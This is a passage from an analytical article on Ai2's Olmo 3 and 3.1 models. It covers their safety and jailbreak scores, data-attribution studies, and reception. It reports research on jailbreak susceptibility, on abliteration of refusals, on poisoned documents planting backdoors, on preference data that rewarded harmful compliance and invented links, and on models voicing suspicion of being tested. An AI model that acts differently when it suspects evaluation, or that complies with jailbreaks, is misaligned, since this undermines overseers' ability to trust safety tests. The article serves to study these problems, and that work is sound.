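The gap already existed after SFT, so DPO and reinforcement learning can't be the main cause. The 7B Think model scored 65.8 after SFT. Instruct training started from that checkpoint, and another round of SFT raised the score to 89.5. The safety prompts came from the same collections in both rounds and made up a similar share of the data. Ettinger and colleagues don't test what caused the difference, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

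One possible explanation is that DeepSeek R1's answers were poor examples. A 32B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output scores 63.6, close to Think 32B's 64.8 after SFT. The similar scores suggest this explanation may be right, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

Thinking itself may also make models easier to jailbreak, perhaps because the reasoning can lead a model to comply. Qwen 3 32B scores 69.0 with thinking on and 81.6 with it off, and Qwen 3 8B scores 68.3 and 78.4. These comparisons are better evidence because each model has the same parameters in both modes. The pattern doesn't always hold, since in the newer Qwen 3 VL series the 8B thinking model scores 82.9 and the 8B model without thinking scores 77.7.

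Another team could distinguish between the two explanations by having a safer model rewrite the answers to the roughly 90,000 safety prompts and then repeating Think SFT. If the score stayed low, R1's answers would no longer be the most likely cause.

### The jump in Olmo 3.1 Think

Olmo 3.1 Think scores 14.8 points higher on safety than Olmo 3 Think, after only a longer reinforcement learning run on the same prompts. The gain is one of the largest changes in the update, but Ai2 barely reports it. In the main text, Ettinger and colleagues describe gains in maths, reasoning and instruction following and call most other benchmarks "largely unchanged", apart from a drop in chat quality. The safety gain appears in the table beside that text, but the overview table near the front has no safety row. Ai2 doesn't list safety among the gains in its December announcement either.

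Most of the gain came from jailbreak benchmarks, with DoAnythingNow accounting for 5.8 of the 14.8 points and WildJailbreak for 3.2. The score also rose from 80.8 to 90.5 on StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark that Ai2 didn't use during development. StrongReject has a different grader, so a quirk of the WildGuard classifier is unlikely to explain the jump.

The longer run made the model refuse more harmless prompts and do slightly worse on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Its accuracy on BBQ fell from 88.2 to 85.5, and its measured bias on ambiguous questions rose from 9.2 to 12.3.

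No published experiment explains the gain. One possible explanation is that the reinforcement learning data contains safety prompts under another name. Ai2 took 7,129 of the chat prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, which includes the safety collections. It extracted reference answers for these prompts, and a language model graded Olmo's answers against them. If some of the references were refusals, Olmo earned rewards for refusing. The original run used about 96,000 prompts in its 750 steps, less than one pass through the data, while the longer run used about 294,000, nearly three passes.

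The Instruct results count somewhat against this idea. Instruct's reinforcement learning data has even more Tülu 3 prompts (18,955), yet the 7B model's safety score fell during that stage. But that run was much shorter, and the model started from a far higher score.

It's also possible that the extra training made the model better at working out what a prompt is really asking for, and so at spotting disguised requests. Or it may have become more likely to refuse in general. The 7.4-point loss on harmless WildJailbreak prompts fits the second explanation, but it is small next to the 46.1-point gain on harmful ones.

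Someone could start by searching the published reinforcement learning prompts for entries from the three safety collections, which would take little work. If there are none, the first hypothesis is wrong. If there are many, a fuller test would be to repeat the longer run without them, at a cost of roughly $226,000 in computing.

### Missing tests and outside tests

All the benchmarks so far measure whether a model refuses, not how much damage it could do if it complied. The closest test of that in the safety appendix is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. Ai2 used 734 of the questions and reports the percentage a model gets wrong, so a higher score counts as safer. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 32.7, which means it answered 67.3 percent correctly, compared with 76.0 percent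 for Qwen 3 32B.

These figures are hard to use because a model can look safer on WMDP just by knowing less, and choosing the right option doesn't show that it could guide someone through a dangerous procedure. The technical report by Ettinger and colleagues has no section on red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make a model misbehave, or on how Ai2 decided that the models were safe enough to release. According to the report, Ai2 chose the final Instruct checkpoint by average score, answer length and its internal "vibe test".

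The model cards add little about safety. In them, Ai2 warns that users can easily prompt the models to generate "harmful and sensitive content", that the models may also produce such content unintentionally, and that users should verify facts. The risk section for the finished Think 32B starts with the same standard wording, which refers to models "without safety filtering". A developer choosing between Think and Instruct would learn more from their safety scores. The European Open Source AI Index rates the openness of data, weights, code, documentation and licences, but has no criterion for safety.

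Some outside testing of Olmo 3.1 appeared in 2026. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* scores Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct for susceptibility to jailbreaks, along with models from Amazon, Anthropic and Google. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* examines whether people can remove refusals from published weights, including those of Olmo 3.1, and finds that newer models are not always harder to alter than their predecessors.

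### Openness and misuse

Supporters of full openness can point out that Olmo 3's data lets outsiders check its safety tuning. Outsiders can count how often R1 complied with harmful prompts, look for bad answers marked as preferred in the DPO set, and search the reinforcement learning data for hidden safety prompts. They can then correct the examples and retrain from the checkpoint before those examples were used. Qwen 3's safety training data is not public, so outsiders can't do any of this with it.

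The argument against releasing the weights is that anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing, or train the base model without the safety prompts. Ai2 can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. If another team repairs the safety training, that helps users who switch to the repaired version but doesn't affect people who don't want it.

This objection applies to every open-weight model. Publishing the data does little to strengthen it, because removing refusals doesn't require the original data, but the benefits depend heavily on the data. Once a developer has decided to release weights, releasing the data too seems worthwhile.

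Whether to release the weights depends on what the model could help someone do. Releasing Olmo 3 probably adds little risk, because Qwen 3 32B was already public, answers more WMDP questions correctly, and refuses fewer harmful WildJailbreak prompts even without tampering. But this argument works only while a comparable or stronger model is already available. Before releasing a model more capable than the other public ones, Ai2 would need to test it properly for dangerous capabilities, because it can't take the weights back.

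## How others have used and judged the release

In October 2026, Ai2 (2026) reported that Google had repeated the training of Olmo 3 7B using its own MaxText software and TPU chips. This is good evidence that a team outside Ai2 can work from the published recipe. Most outside researchers have less computing power and instead want to find out where a model's behaviour comes from.

### OlmoTrace and what a match means

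Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds training documents that share exact wording with a model's answer. It runs in the Ai2 Playground, a website for trying out the models.

1. The user enters a prompt, waits for the answer and clicks "Show OlmoTrace".
2. OlmoTrace looks up stretches of the answer with infini-gram, Ai2's search engine for exact word sequences in very large collections of text.
3. A panel lists documents that contain one of those stretches, with the matching words in bold and some of the surrounding text.

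Willison tried OlmoTrace at launch by asking Olmo 3 Think 32B for a conference bio of himself. The model falsely wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OlmoTrace didn't help explain either mistake, and none of the documents he saw had anything to do with him. One match was the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about someone else.

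An OlmoTrace match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. A stock phrase may appear on thousands of pages, so the model would probably still write it if Ai2 had deleted the page OlmoTrace showed. OlmoTrace also misses documents from which the model learned a fact in different words. A long, unusual match is better evidence, for example that the model copied a passage.

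The surest way to test whether training data causes a behaviour is to change the data and retrain the model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports such an experiment on Olmo 3 7B, which required access to the model's midtraining data. The word "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in that data. The researchers edited the data so that "Chicken" would prompt reasoning instead, then retrained the model. They gave both versions a factorisation problem and started the answer with "Chicken". The model trained on the original data made up a problem about chicken nuggets, while the retrained model solved the problem it had been given.

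### The Georgia Tech study of social reasoning

Retraining a model for every kind of text takes too much computing, so researchers also estimate the text's influence from a finished model. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of the pretraining data help Olmo 3 7B reason about people's feelings and intentions. The team, led from Georgia Tech, started with the 1.26 billion documents left after removing duplicates. It sorted the web pages and PDFs into 576 categories (24 topics by 24 formats) and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. The sample contains 5.68 million documents, or about 10.5 billion tokens.

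For each document, the team computed a gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. It did the same for each question in four multiple-choice benchmarks. If the two directions agree, training on the document should help with the question, and if they are opposed, it should hurt. Scores for single documents are very noisy, so the team averaged them:

influence of a category on a benchmark = mean score over all pairs of a sampled document and a question

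It then converted each average into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average category.

Finally, the team tested whether the high-scoring documents really mattered. It trained the base model to forget the most influential documents in each topic, and separately to forget random documents from the same topic. If the scores identify the right documents, forgetting the influential ones should cost more accuracy. The project's website, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, gives the clearest figures:

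| Benchmark | Ability | Correlation with SocialIQA's profile | z-score of literature / customer support | Extra accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | – | +16.00 | 1.60 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | 0.06 | −7.31 | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science reasoning | 0.22 | −1.92 | −0.26 |
| MMLU STEM | Science knowledge | 0.09 | −5.75 | 0.20 |

Social reasoning draws on different text from the other three abilities. The profiles of those three correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, so knowledge of social science appears closer to knowledge of physics than to social reasoning. Advice-like and conversational formats are among the most helpful categories for SocialIQA, while technical documentation helps most with the other three abilities.

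The forgetting test supports this account for SocialIQA, where the 95 percent confidence interval for the extra loss runs from 1.3 to 2.2 points. For the two knowledge benchmarks, the intervals include zero. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* mentions the SocialIQA result but not the other three.

The science results may be weak partly because the 576 categories leave out code, maths pages, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, as the sorting tool was made for web text. The study also doesn't cover the midtraining data. Influence is averaged per document, and the largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a tiny category can rank first while contributing little overall. Adding customer-support pages about literature, for example, would be a poor way to make a model more perceptive.

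Matlin and colleagues say this kind of attribution is impossible on models without published pretraining data. Even with the data, the project used about 37,000 hours on H200 GPUs, roughly a sixth of the estimated GPU time for pretraining the 7B model, based on Ai2's training speed.

### When the model starts to suspect a test

Safety tests are less useful if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Olmo 3.1 Think's reasoning mentions that it might be in a test almost twice as often as Olmo 3 Think's does. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used the published checkpoints to find out when this behavior develops. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 harmful prompts, sampled eight answers to each, and had another model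 check the reasoning for mentions of a test.

At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2 percent of the reasoning traces mentioned one. The rate was much higher during SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average. The SFT increase has a plausible source in the data. For 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO sets, DeepSeek R1's SFT answers mention a test 21 percent of the time. The figure is 8 percent for the preferred DPO answers and 1.6 percent for the rejected ones. (They measured the 32B model but searched the slightly different 7B data.)

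The fall during DPO is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many preferred answers that don't mention a test. A reader of their LessWrong post objected that DPO trains a model on the difference between the two answers in a pair, and the preferred answers mention tests more often than the rejected ones, so the rate should have risen. This objection seems right, at least for a simple model of DPO. The cause of the fall remains unknown. The rise during reinforcement learning is also unexplained, because Ai2 published the prompts for that stage but not the answers the model wrote during training.

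Voicing suspicion of being tested probably explains little of Olmo 3.1 Think's higher safety score. In the earlier study, models voiced this suspicion in about 3 to 6 percent of answers, and refused 3 to 18 percentage points more often when they did. Even at the top of both ranges, this would add only about 1 point to the refusal rate (0.06 × 18), while the safety score rose by 14.8. However, the study and the safety score use different benchmarks, and a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

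With only the model's weights, they could have compared finished versions, but not found when the change happened during training or searched the SFT answers for its source.

### Finding bad examples, and removing them

Goodfire also studied Dolci's preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which tried to predict what a model would learn from the data before training on it. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that each tend to track one concept, to compare the features in preferred and rejected answers. Their predictions closely matched the changes after DPO (R² = 0.9), but were less accurate for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompts (R² = 0.58).

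Some preferred answers in Dolci comply with harmful requests, and the model became easier to jailbreak after training on them. It also gave more links in answers on sensitive topics, and Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* found that almost all of these links were invented. The paper also reports that targeted changes to the training kept most of DPO's benefits without the loss of safety.

Goodfire ran these experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which it had trained on Dolci, although Ai2 (2026) describes the effects as Olmo's. By Ai2's own scores, Olmo 3.1 Instruct also refused far fewer harmful WildJailbreak prompts after DPO. Goodfire needed only open weights for the model, but an ordinary open-weight release would not have included the pairs of answers.

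In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried deleting the training examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour and retraining the model. They used the midtrained Olmo 3 7B and about 25,000 of the Think SFT examples, and chose seven behaviours, including bold formatting, arguing both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by likely influence, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and repeated the training.

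For most behaviours, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top 10 percent didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Stripping all the bold formatting from the data didn't reduce bold text in the answers. Training on coding problems alone still produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already picked up a general assistant character in midtraining, and that almost any chat data brings it out.

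Refusal was the exception, since removing the top examples weakened it and adding them to the coding data restored it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair Olmo's safety tuning by correcting the safety prompts. But the experiment was small, using 1 percent of the data and training only a small add-on to the model. The resulting model gave usable answers 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Ai2's finished model.

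Bhalla and colleagues had more success with formatting, which they brought back to roughly its level before DPO. The two results are compatible because Bhalla and colleagues tried only to undo what DPO had added, while Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits the model may have had before SFT. Rosser and Lee needed both the SFT data and a checkpoint from before SFT.

### Reception at launch

Willison welcomed the open data mainly for security reasons. He pointed to research by Anthropic in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, in a large model. Publishing the data at least lets outsiders look for such documents, though finding 250 among more than a billion would be difficult. He accepted Ai2's claim to have released the best fully open thinking model of its size but noted that it had few competitors. He also warned that Olmo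 3 would not satisfy people hoping for a model trained only on licensed data.

His main complaint was that the 32B Think model is "absolutely an over-thinker". When he asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it ran for 14 minutes and 43 seconds on his own computer and produced an unrecognisable picture. One drawing is weak evidence of a model's general ability, but the wait matters to anyone running it at home. The Instruct model mostly avoids this problem.

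GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, saw the release as a shift for Ai2, which had presented earlier Olmo models mostly as scientific tools and now also offered them for practical and commercial use. GeekWire repeated Ai2's claim that the base model is 2.5 times as efficient to train as Llama 3.1 8B, and attributed much of the gain to training on fewer tokens. That explanation can't be right, because the figure measures GPU-hours per token, which doesn't include the separate saving from using fewer tokens.

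In his launch post, Lambert, an Ai2 insider, called Olmo 3 32B the best base model of its size, but also described it as "in the same ballpark" as Qwen 2.5, which beats it on several of Ai2's own maths and code tests. His stronger argument was that Olmo gave researchers a newer starting point at a popular size, since Alibaba hadn't released a 32B base model for Qwen 3.

He was blunter when he left Ai2 in June 2026. In *Farewell Ai2*, on his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that Ai2's models were "obviously" far from the frontier, even compared with others of similar size, and that fully open post-training recipes were falling further behind. He saw their value as research infrastructure, and was pleased to hear many graduate students at a leading university say they were building on Olmo.

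### Ratings of openness

The European Open Source AI Index rates Olmo 3.1 Think 32B favourably on every criterion, including code comments and dataset descriptions. Its entry relies partly on papers that predate Olmo 3: a 2024 paper on the first OLMo, cited for the architecture, and a 2025 conference paper. The index does not assess whether closed models generated some of the training text.

Nextcloud, which makes open-source software for file sharing and office work, gives Olmo 3 its top "Ethical AI" rating, green, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (November 2026). The rating measures openness, and green requires open-source software for training and running the model, weights that users can host themselves, and public training data. Despite its name, the rating does not assess how the model behaves.

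Nextcloud also includes the 7B model as one of the models it supplies for its AI assistant. Marcel Klehr, an engineer there, said the company chose this size because it can't assume that users have 16 or 32 GB of graphics memory. He would like better tool use and support for images and other media, and Ai2 says it is working on both. He also thinks more customers would use AI if a fully open model performed as well as the others. Ai2 names the German federal government as a Nextcloud customer but doesn't say whether the government uses Olmo.

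### Departures and later models

Ai2 lost much of the Olmo team within months of the release. In March 2026, GeekWire reported that chief executive Ali Farhadi was leaving to work on larger models than Ai2 could afford. Bill Hilf, the board chair, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", but that work on Olmo would continue.

By May, at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Eight of the ten people named in the article co-wrote the Olmo 3 technical report. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures" and said its mission was unchanged. The ten were a small part of a staff of about 200, but they included the core of the Olmo team.

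Money was part of the reason. Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, switched from an overall annual budget to grants for specific proposals. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* says the fund prefers applied AI to expensive model research. The fund has said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same".

Ai2 has nevertheless kept training models from scratch. Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7B model from March 2026, combines attention, which can look up details anywhere in earlier text, with recurrent layers, which keep a compact running summary of that text. Ai2 reports it matched Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on MMLU with 49 percent fewer training tokens. In October, Ai2 said the next Olmo was in pretraining. It will combine the hybrid design with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model.

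On 30 November, Ai2 released Olmicro, five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. All five use the hybrid design and the same three-stage recipe, and they come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest averages 56.5 on the base-model tests, about level with SmolLM3 3B, which scored 56.7 after training on more than twice as many tokens. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. Olmicro is therefore a better choice than Olmo 3 for a small lab that wants to vary the pretraining.

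Neither Hybrid nor Olmicro replaces the 32B models, so Olmo 3.1 is still the Olmo to choose for difficult tasks in late 2026. It may no longer lead all fully open models. K2-V2 was already ahead on general knowledge and science in 2025, and Ai2's comparisons from that year don't cover later competitors. Its position is stronger in research, where Matlin and colleagues chose it in 2026 because it had the most comprehensive evaluation methods of the models they considered with open data and checkpoints.
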